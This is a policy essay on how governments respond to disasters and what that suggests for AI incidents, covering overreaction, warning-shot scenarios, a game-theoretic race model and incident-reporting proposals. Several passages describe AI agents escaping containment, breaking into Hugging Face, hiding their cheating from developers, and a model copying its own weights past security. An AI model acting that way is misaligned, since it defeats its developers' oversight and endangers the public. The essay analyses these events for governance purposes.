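Policymakers sometimes overreact on purpose. Maor, in *Understanding policy over- and underreactions in times of crisis*, argues that an apparently excessive commitment can work because it overwhelms people's doubts. Within a month of Lehman Brothers' failure in 2008, when nobody could tell what banks' assets were worth, Congress authorized $700 billion for a rescue. It cut the sum to $475 billion in the Dodd-Frank Act, after the panic had passed. In 2012 Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro. He gave no details, and the promise succeeded partly because it was so sweeping.

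Such commitments let a leader look decisive before anyone has worked out what caused the event or what drawbacks the response will have. American voters reward presidents for disaster relief but not for preparedness, so a dramatic response brings more credit than prevention would have. A leader can also claim to have stopped a feared attack that never comes, but if it does come, the leader will find it much harder to defend having done too little than too much.

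Maor's terms are awkward because he defines overreaction as imposing costs without offsetting benefits, but counts the bank rescue and Draghi's promise as successes. It would be clearer to say that these measures looked out of proportion at the time but turned out to be worth it. When applied to Germany's reactors, *overreaction* means something worse.

He also sets a demanding test for showing that an excess was deliberate, which requires evidence that officials knew the response was disproportionate, chose measures likely to make it so, and debated the choice carefully. That would be hard to show for most of the cases in the table. Angela Merkel had strong electoral reasons to close reactors, but she may also have meant what she said about Fukushima.

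Governments can also choose to do too little. The signs of this that Maor lists include waiting for more information and promising that a policy will not disadvantage particular groups. House Speaker Mike Johnson's wish to let AI companies police themselves comes close to such a choice.

### When fear corrects neglect

A frightened public may be making up for years of inattention. Kuran and Sunstein accept this, saying that campaigns built on vivid stories can do a lot of good by overcoming apathy, and that people who privately worry about a problem may keep quiet until somebody else makes it respectable to speak. Sunstein later wrote in *Worst-Case Scenarios* that vivid examples can be "the solution, not the problem" when people are ignoring a real danger.

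Regulators have reason to care about risks that individuals sensibly ignore. A 1 in 500,000 chance of dying is hardly worth one person's worry, but if 200 million people face it, about 400 of them will die.

The response should therefore be compared with what the government was doing before. If a danger justifies spending $50 million a year and a scare raises spending from nothing to $80 million, the government wastes some money but is probably closer to the right amount than it was. The 1962 drug law may have been like this. It delayed useful medicines but also removed about a thousand products that did not work.

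This defence works only if the government had neglected the problem before the disaster. German regulators had not been ignoring the country's reactors, and closing them replaced one danger with a larger one. Congress had already considered and refused many of the surveillance powers in the PATRIOT Act.

Scholars also disagree about who should decide that people's fears are mistaken. In *Fear of Democracy* (2005), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues criticise Sunstein for wanting to hand more of these decisions to experts insulated from politics. They argue that people's cultural values shape what they fear, so what looks like a mistake about risk may partly be a disagreement about what kind of society to have. Sunstein agrees that people can reasonably care whether a risk is voluntary or falls mostly on the poor, but he thinks ignorance of the odds explains more of the gap between experts and the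 public. Both sides are probably right about nuclear power, where values divide people and many also misjudge the danger.

### What research on other disasters has found

Thomas Birkland, who developed John Kingdon's idea of the focusing event, has studied a wider range of disasters. *After Disaster* (1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) adds aviation security and homeland security, and examines whether governments learned anything. Birkland separates learning from mere change (Reiners, 2007, *Review of Lessons of Disaster*). A legislature that passes an old bill after an attack has changed policy, but it has learned only if it took in new information about what went wrong.

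Birkland found more learning after earthquakes than after hurricanes. Seismologists and engineers had spent years working out how to make buildings safer and were ready with advice after each earthquake. No comparable group of experts pressed for measures to prevent hurricane damage, and politicians concentrated on relief. The presence of an expert group is a better version of the "ready proposal" explanation, because such a group can revise its ideas after each disaster, as the FDA's officials did in 1937.

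Birkland looks for changes in how people understand a problem and in who is allied with whom, as well as in the law. By that standard, the Hugging Face break-in has had more effect than the lack of legislation suggests, because it helped bring Republicans such as Josh Hawley together with Democrats who want AI regulated.

The largest comparison of the kind of disasters covered here is Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), in *Policy Shock*, a book of ten case studies of offshore oil, nuclear power and finance. The responses ranged from cosmetic changes that hid inaction to stricter standards and entirely new institutions. Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, a talk given while the book was in preparation, lists what seems to separate serious reform from the cosmetic kind:

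- officials had already invested heavily in a reform that opponents had blocked;
- the harm was severe, with identifiable victims and villains;
- people felt that the same thing could happen to them;
- somebody told a persuasive story about what the crisis meant;
- several similar crises happened in a row.

Most of these factors appear in the earlier cases. Merkel's argument that Japan was as technically advanced as Germany illustrates the third, and the WorldCom fraud, six months after Enron's bankruptcy, illustrates the last.

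Two oil spills show that severity alone is not enough to bring about major legislation. The *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989 killed nobody directly, but Congress, which had been stuck on oil-spill bills for more than a decade, passed a major law the next year. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed eleven workers and released nearly five million barrels of oil, about twenty times as much. The Interior Department reorganised the agency responsible for drilling and tightened its rules, but Congress passed no major law on drilling safety. Balleisen wondered in 2014 whether that response was merely cosmetic.

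He also notes that reform after a crisis often takes a decade or more, because working out the causes and writing the rules are both slow. The AI incidents of 2026 are only months old, so it is too early to conclude that they won't lead to reform.

Wiener (2014), in *Recalibrating Risk*, adds that people in a safer society may find the same event more scandalous because they no longer expect it. This would help explain why the 1979 nuclear accident in Pennsylvania caused such alarm though it harmed almost nobody. The same reasoning suggests that people will react less to AI failures if they get used to them, as Gwern Branwen fears.

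*The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* compares financial laws that followed crises with laws that did not. It finds that the crisis laws had larger effects, partly because heavy news coverage gave legislators a reason to pass something big, and that more liberal Congresses tended to pass them. This timing is unhelpful because regulators should tighten rules during booms and loosen them after crashes, as McDonnell argues in *Dampening Financial Regulatory Cycles*.

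### Why famous disasters can mislead

People remember many disasters because a famous law followed, so a list of well-known cases makes reform look more likely than it is. Diethylene glycol, the solvent in Elixir Sulfanilamide, also killed dozens of children in Haiti in the mid-1990s and in the Gambia in 2022, but those poisonings seldom appear in discussions of how disasters lead to reform. The near miss at Davis-Besse in 1977 would be forgotten too if Three Mile Island had not happened eighteen months later.

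*Policy Shock* has the same problem, as its editors, Balleisen and colleagues, acknowledge. They chose crises that were usually followed by some regulatory change, because they wanted to study how it happened, not how often. They suggest that American mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have produced little significant change, and they mention that no crisis preceded the acid rain programme Congress created in 1990.

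Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin's study of American mass shootings avoids this problem because they did not choose shootings based on the laws that followed. They found that mass shootings were followed by more gun bills but no significant increase in stricter gun laws. This result deserves more weight than any single case in the table. It should lower expectations of how much regulation the next AI incident will bring, though gun control is unusually partisan.

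Thirteen responses are also too few to test six explanations properly, and most of them are American. They are not independent either. Many Germans judged Fukushima through their memories of Chernobyl, and the nuclear companies that founded a world association in 1989 copied the American one from 1979. If one or two cases had turned out differently, another explanation might look best.

Calling a response an overreaction means putting a value on harm that did not happen. Even *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment*, a later article by Maor, treats overreaction as both an objective fact and a matter of interpretation. For Germany's reactors the judgement is fairly safe, because we can compare thousands of reactor-years of experience with the deaths from coal. For the PATRIOT Act it depends on how much privacy is worth, and people differ about that even when they agree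 on how few plots the phone records exposed. AI has no comparable record. A year's pause in development would be a small sacrifice if Hubinger's estimate is roughly right and a serious mistake if the danger is negligible, and a mid-sized disaster caused by a weaker system might not show which is true.

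## How different AI disasters would probably be answered

Governments would respond differently to an AI disaster depending on its type. People would most easily blame AI for damage done by agents that had escaped from a known company, and least easily for a pandemic. In several plausible cases governments would probably spend more on AI afterwards, because systems that help attackers also help defenders.

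### Eight conditions for a useful warning

In 2026, researchers who want to halt the development of the most advanced AI proposed a checklist for predicting whether an event would lead to effective action against superintelligence. The event has to be likely, and it has to happen early enough that people can still respond. People have to feel its effects, and it has to be sudden, because people get used to harm that builds up slowly. It should be unexpected, since an event that everybody predicted changes few minds. People must attribute it to AI, whether or not they are right. It must cause a backlash against AI development, and there must be a workable response with well-placed supporters.

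The researchers left out the last condition when they compared scenarios because it depends on preparation rather than on the disaster. They judged two of the scenarios roughly as follows.

| Condition | Pandemic made with AI help | AI-driven attack on power or water |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Plausible | Plausible; attackers already use AI agents |
| Timely | Doubtful; governments might be too busy with the pandemic | Probably |
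| Visceral | Yes | Yes, if it disrupts daily life |
| Sudden | Yes | Doubtful; attacks may get worse gradually |
| Unexpected | Yes | Doubtful; people have heard such warnings for years |
| Attributed to AI | Probably not | Probably |
| Causes a backlash | Unlikely | Unlikely, unless the harm is severe |

The checklist counts only responses that would restrain AI development enough to prevent extinction, so a disaster could fail it and still lead to good rules for laboratories or water companies. The condition about surprise also fits the historical cases poorly, since Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley only after the second big accounting scandal.

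### A pandemic made with AI help

Suppose a small group uses an AI model to alter a virus, and the outbreak kills several thousand people before health officials contain it. The nearest precedent is COVID-19, whose origin is still disputed, as is the origin of the 1918 influenza pandemic. Tracing an outbreak to a chatbot would be even harder, because a virus designed with AI help might look just like a natural one.

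The best evidence would be a record of the attacker's conversation with the AI. AI companies tend to keep conversations for long only if their software flags them as dangerous, and a safeguard that failed to block the request might have failed to flag it too. A company that did find evidence might prefer to hide it. A careful attacker could split the work between several accounts and models, or use a downloadable model and leave no record with any company.

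If police caught the culprits, the outbreak would look less like COVID-19 and more like the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. The FBI took almost seven years to name the man it blamed, who worked at the Army's biodefence laboratory. By then Congress had set aside $5.6 billion for vaccines and drugs against such weapons. Many more American laboratories were also working with dangerous germs, so the response had given more people access to the kind of material the attacker used.

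After an AI-assisted outbreak, companies would have a similar argument for expansion. *If Anyone Builds It* imagines them saying that the danger was always AI in the wrong hands, and that they must now rush to build a model for pandemic defence. They would be partly right, since AI could help design vaccines, and reformers failed to get enough money for vaccines and early detection after COVID-19. But pandemic defence would not address other dangers from AI. A severe pandemic might also occupy governments for years while AI companies kept working.

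### An attack on power or water supplies

Public reaction to a cyberattack seems to depend more on how much it disrupts ordinary life than on the attackers' technical skill. In May 2021 criminals broke into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries petrol and jet fuel to the south-eastern United States, and demanded a ransom. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down. Drivers queued for petrol, and the company paid $4.4 million. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but few people outside the security profession remember it.

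The American response to the pipeline attack was narrow and fairly sensible. Within weeks, federal officials required pipeline companies to report attacks, and in March 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting attacks against critical infrastructure. Neither measure addressed the makers of the attackers' tools. A moderately damaging attack that used AI would probably lead to more rules of this kind.

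The comparison fails if AI makes attacks much more common. The Colonial attackers needed skill, some of which AI agents can now supply. In 2025 Anthropic disrupted a campaign in which its own Claude Code agent had done most of the work. Attackers also used coding agents to break into nine Mexican government agencies, and their use of agents was evident from how quickly they changed their code. In July 2026 an attack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota, although nobody has confirmed that AI played a part. If such attacks get steadily worse, there may never be a single one that makes people demand action.

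Even an attack that everyone blamed on AI could increase spending on it. When Anthropic disclosed the 2025 campaign, it argued that the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers also make it crucial for defence. The argument is reasonable as long as defenders get strong models early enough to repair their systems first, but it would be less convincing if the attacks kept succeeding anyway. In the June 2026 withdrawal, officials tried to control who could use two models but did not ask Anthropic to stop building stronger ones, which suggests how they would think after such an attack.

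An attack that cut off heating in winter and killed hundreds of people would be closer to September 11. Governments would probably ask for more surveillance, and AI companies' records of what people ask would be an obvious target. Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act has lapsed, but officials could revive its wording. If a foreign state had carried out the attack, most of the anger would fall on that state, and the attacked country would have a strong reason to build more military AI.

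### Agents that escape and do serious damage

The closest precedent for a disaster caused by escaped AI agents is Three Mile Island, where operators repeated a mistake that had done no damage at the Davis-Besse plant. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 may prove to be a similar warning, for example, if the next group of agents gets into hospital computers and people die.

Everyone would soon know which company had run the agents if it admitted the escape or investigators traced the agents to it. The company would have logs of what the agents did, and outside assessors already work with the leading laboratories. Other AI companies would have good reason to fear being blamed for a rival's mistake, as nuclear companies did when they founded their inspection body in 1979.

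But a damaged reactor stays where it is, while AI agents might copy themselves to other computers, so investigators might not know whether the accident was over. Engineers could also explain what had gone wrong, while AI developers often cannot explain their models' behaviour. And the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could refuse licences until companies met its new requirements. No American agency clearly has that power over AI models that companies use only internally.

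How much people learned from an escape would depend on what the agents had done. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests that the most persuasive event would be a model clearly trying to copy its own weights out of a company's computers and defeating security measures to do it. This would show that the model was capable and working against its developers. A model that wrote insecure code, or discussed escaping only after heavy prompting, would be much less convincing. But a model able to steal its own weights might already be able to cause a catastrophe.

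A failed attempt might even reassure people. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* compares such attempts to the near misses of the Cold War. Some people see those as proof that nuclear war was close, and others as proof that it was never going to happen, because no city has suffered a nuclear attack since 1945.

This disaster is the most likely of the four to lead to limits on AI development itself. The harm would come from a laboratory's own work, so the company could hardly blame a terrorist or a foreign government. Congress also has draft bills that cover models used only inside companies.

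### A financial crash caused by AI systems

A crash caused by AI trading systems would most resemble October 1987, when American share prices fell by more than a fifth in a day. Many large investors were using computer programs that sold automatically as prices fell, which pushed prices down further. Exchanges then introduced rules that halt trading after a steep fall, but little other new regulation followed. In May 2010 American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, and regulators responded with similar halts for individual shares.

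Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, imagines a trading agent whose owner tells it only to maximise returns, so it sets off a worldwide collapse to manipulate prices. A more ordinary cause would be many firms relying on the same few models and selling at the same moment. In that case no single system would have malfunctioned, and people might blame the banks that used the models before blaming the developers.

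Financial regulators could act without a new law, so their response would probably be quick, competent and limited to trading. They might test the models that banks use or restrict how fast automated systems can sell. These would be sensible financial regulations, but they would hardly affect AI development.

The comparison with 1987 would not hold if large banks went bankrupt, because that crash did not cause a banking crisis. A government that had to rescue the banks would face something closer to 2008, with years of lawmaking and lobbying. Voters might also turn to the far right, as Funke and colleagues found they did after earlier banking crises. Laws passed then might focus on punishing banks and leave the AI companies alone.

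### Why a warning might not slow the race

Competition, as well as public anger, affects whether AI development slows down. Tan models two rivals, such as the United States and China, racing to be first to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at all intellectual work. In the model, a warning shot alone does not slow the rivals and may make them speed up.

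In the model, the leader is the side that deploys first. It pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and the leader wins a prize worth *V*. Otherwise the system causes a catastrophe that costs each side *D*. The follower pays nothing to deploy and suffers the same catastrophe. Tan allows the follower a share of the prize but expects it to be close to zero, and if it is exactly zero the expected payoffs are:

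- leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*

A side prefers to lead when the first amount is larger than the second. Both amounts include the expected cost of the catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, so the difference between them is *πV* − *I*. Each side will therefore want to lead whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

For example, suppose that deploying costs 10, the prize is worth 45, and each side thinks a system has an 80% chance of being safe. A catastrophe would cost each side 100. Leading is worth 36 − 20 − 10 = 6, and following is worth −20. Now suppose a warning shot convinces both sides that a catastrophe would cost 200. Both payoffs fall by 20, so leading is still better by 26.

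| Situation | Leading | Following | If nobody deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 6 | −20 | 0 |
| After the warning | −14 | −40 | 0 |
| Before the warning, if each side thinks its rival's system is only 75% likely to be safe | 6 | −25 | 0 |
| After the warning, with the same distrust | −14 | −50 | 0 |

After the warning, each side expects to lose by deploying, but to lose more if its rival deploys first. Tan calls the range of conditions where this happens the "suicide region", and it grows as the harm from a catastrophe increases.

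The bottom two rows show how a warning can speed up the race. When each side thinks its own safety work is better, the advantage of leading rises from 31 to 36 after the warning, and the smallest prize worth racing for falls from 6.25 to zero. The more a side fears a catastrophe, the more it wants to keep the decision away from a rival it considers careless. Tan notes that the heads of leading AI companies have justified competing on such grounds, including Elon Musk, who presented his company xAI as a correction to its rivals.

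David Krueger prefers to compare AI with nuclear weapons, but Tan argues that the two differ in a crucial way. In a nuclear standoff, a country that does not strike first can expect peace to continue. The damage a war would do is therefore only a reason not to strike, and the greater that damage, the more cautious each side becomes.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that if one side waits, the other will deploy. If both wait, each gets zero, as the last column shows. A side that expected its rival to wait would have deployed before the warning, to get 6 instead of 0, but would wait after it, because deploying would now bring −14. The warning therefore makes a mutual pause stable, as long as each side can check that the other is complying. Tan acknowledges that a RAND Corporation model gives a similar result for rivals who choose before a race begins, but thinks the real race is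 already under way. The mathematics cannot show whether the United States and China could still stop together.

The example also assumes that the warning changes only the cost of a catastrophe. People would learn more about its probability from escaped agents. If both sides lowered their estimate of safety from 80% to 50%, the smallest prize worth racing for would rise from 12.5 to 20. That would stop some races, but not one for a prize of 45.

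The cancellation also requires both sides to suffer equally, and the strong pressure to go first assumes that the winner takes almost everything. Neither condition holds for a mid-sized disaster today. The company responsible would face lawsuits and lose customers, while its rivals would still have products to sell. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that such losses can cause a delay, though a short one.

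Tan concludes that a warning shot would help only if it changed these payoffs. Governments could impose a penalty on the leader alone. In the example, a penalty of 200, owed if the system proved unsafe, would lower the value of leading from 6 to −34, which is worse than following. Tan concedes that no company or government could put up enough money to cover a global catastrophe, but even a smaller penalty would make each side more careful. The rivals could also agree to share the prize.

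### What sceptics said would change their minds

A disaster might also fail to persuade people who doubt that AI could destroy humanity. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute. They brought together 11 people who worried about AI and 11 sceptics to read, argue and make forecasts for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

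The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, and the worriers' fell from 25% to 20%. Both groups also said what their estimate would be if certain things happened by 2030.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics' median | Worriers' median |
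|---|---|---|
| One AI disaster that kills more than 10,000 people or does over $10 billion of damage within three days | 0.25% | 32% |
| Two AI disasters, the second larger (ten-minute forecast) | 0.32% | 37% |
| Two AI disasters, the second larger (hour-long forecast) | 1.3% | 17% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | 1% | 25% |

In the two questions about a pair of disasters, the first disaster had to kill at least 10,000 people or do at least $1 billion of damage, and the second had to kill at least 100,000 or do at least $10 billion. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* reports that sceptics would reach only 0.25% after such a pair, but that figure comes from the question about a single disaster.

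Some of the sceptics' caution is reasonable, though their answers look complacent. Financial damage alone could meet the conditions, and a bad hurricane can do more than $10 billion of damage without being much evidence about human extinction. Many sceptics also expected people to respond well to early signs of danger, so they may have thought that a disaster would lead to better safeguards. A rise from 0.1% to 1.3% is also thirteenfold. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of most people dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance. A disaster might therefore lead sceptics to support regulation even if they still thought extinction very unlikely.

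The numbers are too unstable to support a stronger conclusion. Each group had only 11 people, and they were guessing about their own future opinions. When the worriers spent an hour on the question instead of ten minutes, two disasters went from raising their median estimate to lowering it, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Some worriers probably expected the disasters to provoke a strong response in time.

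The study's sceptics gave a 5% chance, and its worriers 30%, that by 2030 a developer would try to disable an expensive AI system after the system sought power, for example by hacking on its own initiative. This has arguably already happened, since OpenAI shut down an internal system that had escaped its test environment in July 2026. The sceptics had said that such an event would put their estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.2%.

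The participants would pay most attention to people like themselves. Of all the events that could happen by 2030, the typical sceptic would learn most from other superforecasters becoming worried, and the typical worrier would learn most from well-known alignment researchers becoming less worried. The second event would not change the typical sceptic's estimate at all. The public may react the same way after a disaster. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* argues that political groups now get such different information that a warning may no longer alert a whole country at once.

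### Whose model caused the harm

The source of the model would affect the response as much as the type of harm would. If terrorists used a freely downloadable model, no company could switch it off, because copies would remain on computers around the world. Politicians would look for something they could still control, such as who may publish models, buy powerful chips or rent large amounts of computing power.

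Such controls could easily become illiberal, because enforcing them strictly would require officials to know what people run on their own computers. They could also lead to regulatory capture, because the biggest American laboratories mostly sell access to private models and would gain customers if governments restricted the free alternatives. The laws might do little about the original danger, since many of the best downloadable models are Chinese and an attacker would already have a copy. Researchers and small companies that use these models legally would bear most of the burden.

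After a disaster at a leading laboratory, politicians would have a named company with executives to question and money to pay damages. They would probably consider licences, resident inspectors and limits on how fast models may improve, all of which appear in the bills of December 2026. These measures fit the danger better, but lawmakers could get them wrong in several ways.

- Rules on public release would miss models that a company uses only internally, including the agents that attacked Hugging Face.
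- A law that punished the company for admitting an accident would teach other companies to hide theirs.
- If the government shut down a careful laboratory, its customers might move to less tested models, much as Germany burned more coal after it closed its reactors.
- Officials might take over the laboratory and continue the race in secret, which is one of Rob Bensinger's fears.

Tan's model also suggests that an accident at one side's laboratory could make the other side more willing to race. Suppose both sides start with an 80% chance of safety and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100. If one side has an accident and the other lowers its estimate of that rival's safety to 70%, the smallest prize the second side will race for falls from 12.5 to zero. An accident in China could therefore make American companies hurry, or the other way round, unless each side also concluded that its own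 systems were less safe than it had thought.

Two events in 2026 offer a little evidence that the government's response depends on the source of the danger. When officials feared that foreigners would misuse Anthropic's models, they imposed compulsory controls within days. After OpenAI lost control of its own agents, they took ten weeks to produce a voluntary accord. The cases differ in other ways, including the administration's relations with each company, so the source may not explain the different responses.

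Choosing a response would be harder if the disaster involved a model that thieves had stolen from a leading laboratory and published. Some politicians would blame the laboratory's weak security, and others would blame the people who downloaded the model. Each group could then use the disaster to argue for the controls it already wanted.

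## What can be prepared before a disaster

Governments and companies can prepare for an AI disaster even though they can't choose which one comes first. In the first days afterward, officials can use only the plans, contacts and legal powers they already have. Over the following year, draft laws and investigators' findings matter more.

### Draft laws and laws that wait for a trigger

The legal think tank LawAI makes the broadest case for drafting early. By late August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had announced serious failures to contain AI agents. At an event that month, according to LawAI (2026), Mackenzie Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate, more insight into the models companies use internally, and defined government powers to respond, all before the next major incident. LawAI's Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock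 call the wider strategy "radical optionality". Under it, governments would avoid heavy rules for now but quickly build the institutions, sources of information and legal authority that take years to set up.

A legislature can also pass a law now and have it take effect later. A model clause from LawAI would delay a ban on exporting certain risky models until the Commerce Secretary found that an AI tool could identify the models covered. The tool would need false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1% each and could cost no more than $10,000 per check. LawAI concedes that a Secretary who disliked the law could keep the ban from taking effect by never making the finding.

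Instead, a law could be written to take effect within days of a disaster and without a vote. But the law might not fit the disaster. If the drug bill of 1937 had taken effect automatically after the Elixir deaths, it would have lacked the section on safety tests.

### Reporting incidents and investigating them

Carson (2026) argues in *The people building the most powerful AI* that companies should have to report serious incidents during internal training and testing, and keep the logs. Carson runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI rules. The July break-in shows why the logs matter, because OpenAI's staff had cleared the agents' message board without knowing it existed.

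Reporting rules depend on what counts as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions. The EU's AI Act mostly covers harm that has already happened. It gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen for other cases. California's law also covers some events that hurt nobody, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, and New York's final law uses the same definition.

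That clause comes closest to describing the July break-in, in which agents hid their cheating. But it excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour and applies only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report.

Sidhu and colleagues also found that AI, unlike older high-risk industries, has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses. Such a system might have passed the warning from Davis-Besse on to Three Mile Island. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a recommendation that AI developers decide ahead of time which events they will report.

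Aviation offers a model for investigating incidents once they are reported. Airlines fly the planes, regulators write the rules and separate boards investigate accidents. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that without this separation, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) sends investigators within hours and usually publishes its first findings in about a month and the probable cause within two years. Courts cannot use its reports as evidence in suits for damages, so companies have less reason to obstruct it. An AI board could secure the logs in the first days and check whether any escaped agents were still running, then spend the next year finding out why they had escaped.

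The collision of an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people, shows the strength and limits of an investigator like the NTSB. Six weeks later the NTSB urged aviation officials to restrict helicopter flights near the airport, and they did so within days. Congress was much slower. *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* (Shepardson, 2026) reported in July 2026 that competing measures had been deadlocked for months. Legislators were still negotiating in October, according to *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (Roll Call, 2026). An investigator gets quick results when a regulator already has the power to act on its advice, and it is doubtful that any regulator has that power over AI models used only inside companies.

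The United States has tried something similar for hacking. President Biden created a Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone networks. In November 2026, members of both parties proposed a law to create a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). It would be harder for a president to dismiss the members of a board created by Congress.

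### Thresholds agreed in advance

Leading AI companies already publish policies on what they will do if tests show that a model has a particular dangerous ability. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, want Chinese regulators to make such policies compulsory. They point to a 2025 framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI. Under it, a developer adds safeguards and oversight when a model approaches a "yellow line". Crossing a "red line", such as making it easier to acquire harmful biological agents, can lead to limits on further development or release.

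A company's policy binds only that company, and the people who would have to work together in a crisis may never have compared plans. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public registry of response plans. A government body would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's computers but then fails to improve itself. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what money or staff they had set aside. The registry would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. Companies might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when the conditions in their own plan were met.

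If everyone involved said beforehand how they would respond to a disaster, a cloud provider would know in the first days whether a developer intended to shut its agents down or study them while they ran. Over the following year, officials could compare what everyone did with what they had promised.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that standards set in advance can stop a release, though OpenAI was judging its own model. But standards can be loosened later, as when Congress raised Dodd-Frank's clear threshold for strict bank supervision after eight years. Mengesha argues that false alarms would erode trust in the triggers and create pressure to relax them. Anthropic's policy already allows it to lower its safeguards if a rival crosses a threshold without them.

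### Emergency plans for loss of control

Ordinary plans for computer security incidents cover leaked data but not the theft of an AI model or a model that works against its developer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) therefore calls for response manuals tested in exercises, and for tools that can isolate affected machines or restore a system to an earlier, safe version. State law does not fill the gap, because California and New York designed their laws for routine oversight rather than for a crisis (*An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared*, The Progressive, 2026).

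In a 2025 study, RAND, an American research organisation, divided the response to a loss of control over an AI system into detecting it, escalating it to people with authority, and containing it. Escalation is easy to neglect. A useful plan would settle who may order a data centre to shut down, whom that person calls first, and how to confirm that no copies of the system are running elsewhere.

China has put AI into its general emergency system. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines for companies that run generative AI services, with ten types of incident and four levels of severity. They follow the four phases that Chinese law uses for any emergency:

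1. prevention and preparedness;
2. monitoring and early warning;
3. response and rescue;
4. recovery and reconstruction.

Zhang and colleagues think that China's current rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophes is underdeveloped. The wider system, which China has been building since the early 2000s, also has a poor record on early warning. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the new coronavirus. The monitoring phase fails if people are punished for reporting bad news, and AI company employees may face similar pressure.

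The most ambitious plan comes from Barnett and Scher (2025) of MIRI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they want countries to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere if they decide to. It would include monitoring the specialised chips that large models need. In Tan's model of the AI race, a warning makes a mutual pause stable only if each side can check on the other, and the Off Switch would provide those checks. Barnett and Scher favour using it, but argue that even people who doubt their fears should want the option. They acknowledge some risk of it locking in a bad regime. A system able to find and stop every large AI project would be very useful to an authoritarian government.

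### Inspection by the industry itself

An industry body could start work sooner than a new regulator. After an accident, its inspectors could help the company responsible within days and spend the next year looking for the same fault at other companies. The best precedent is the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), although it was backed by a federal regulator.

Accounting is the best counterexample. Before 2002, large American accounting firms reviewed one another's work, and Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a passing review around the time Enron collapsed. Accounting firms apparently did not fear a rival's bad audit the way reactor operators feared a rival's accident. AI companies might share the operators' fear, but they compete much more directly than electricity companies do. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give outside evaluators lasting access.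 Carson welcomes this but wants the law to guarantee it, with government examiners working alongside the evaluators.

### Frazier's warning and the reply

Many of these measures need someone with the legal authority to act, and that authority can be abused. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier warned in October that growing fear of an AI catastrophe could make it normal for state and federal officials to use emergency powers before any emergency occurs. The libertarian Cato Institute published his article, *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Frazier, 2026). In January he had criticised state legislators for rushing to ban uses of AI amid public outcry, in *Beware of panic policies*.

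A good deal of evidence supports his concern. Presidents already have more than 130 powers they can use once they declare a national emergency, and most need little more than a signature, according to Healy's *Restoring Congressional Oversight over Emergency Powers*. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. No disaster was involved; Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026) describes the threat as part of a dispute over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. On 2 December Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Alarms blare as 'unprecedented threat' facing US roils lawmaker* (2026). He wanted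 a pause on advanced AI, but a president could use the same words to claim new powers.

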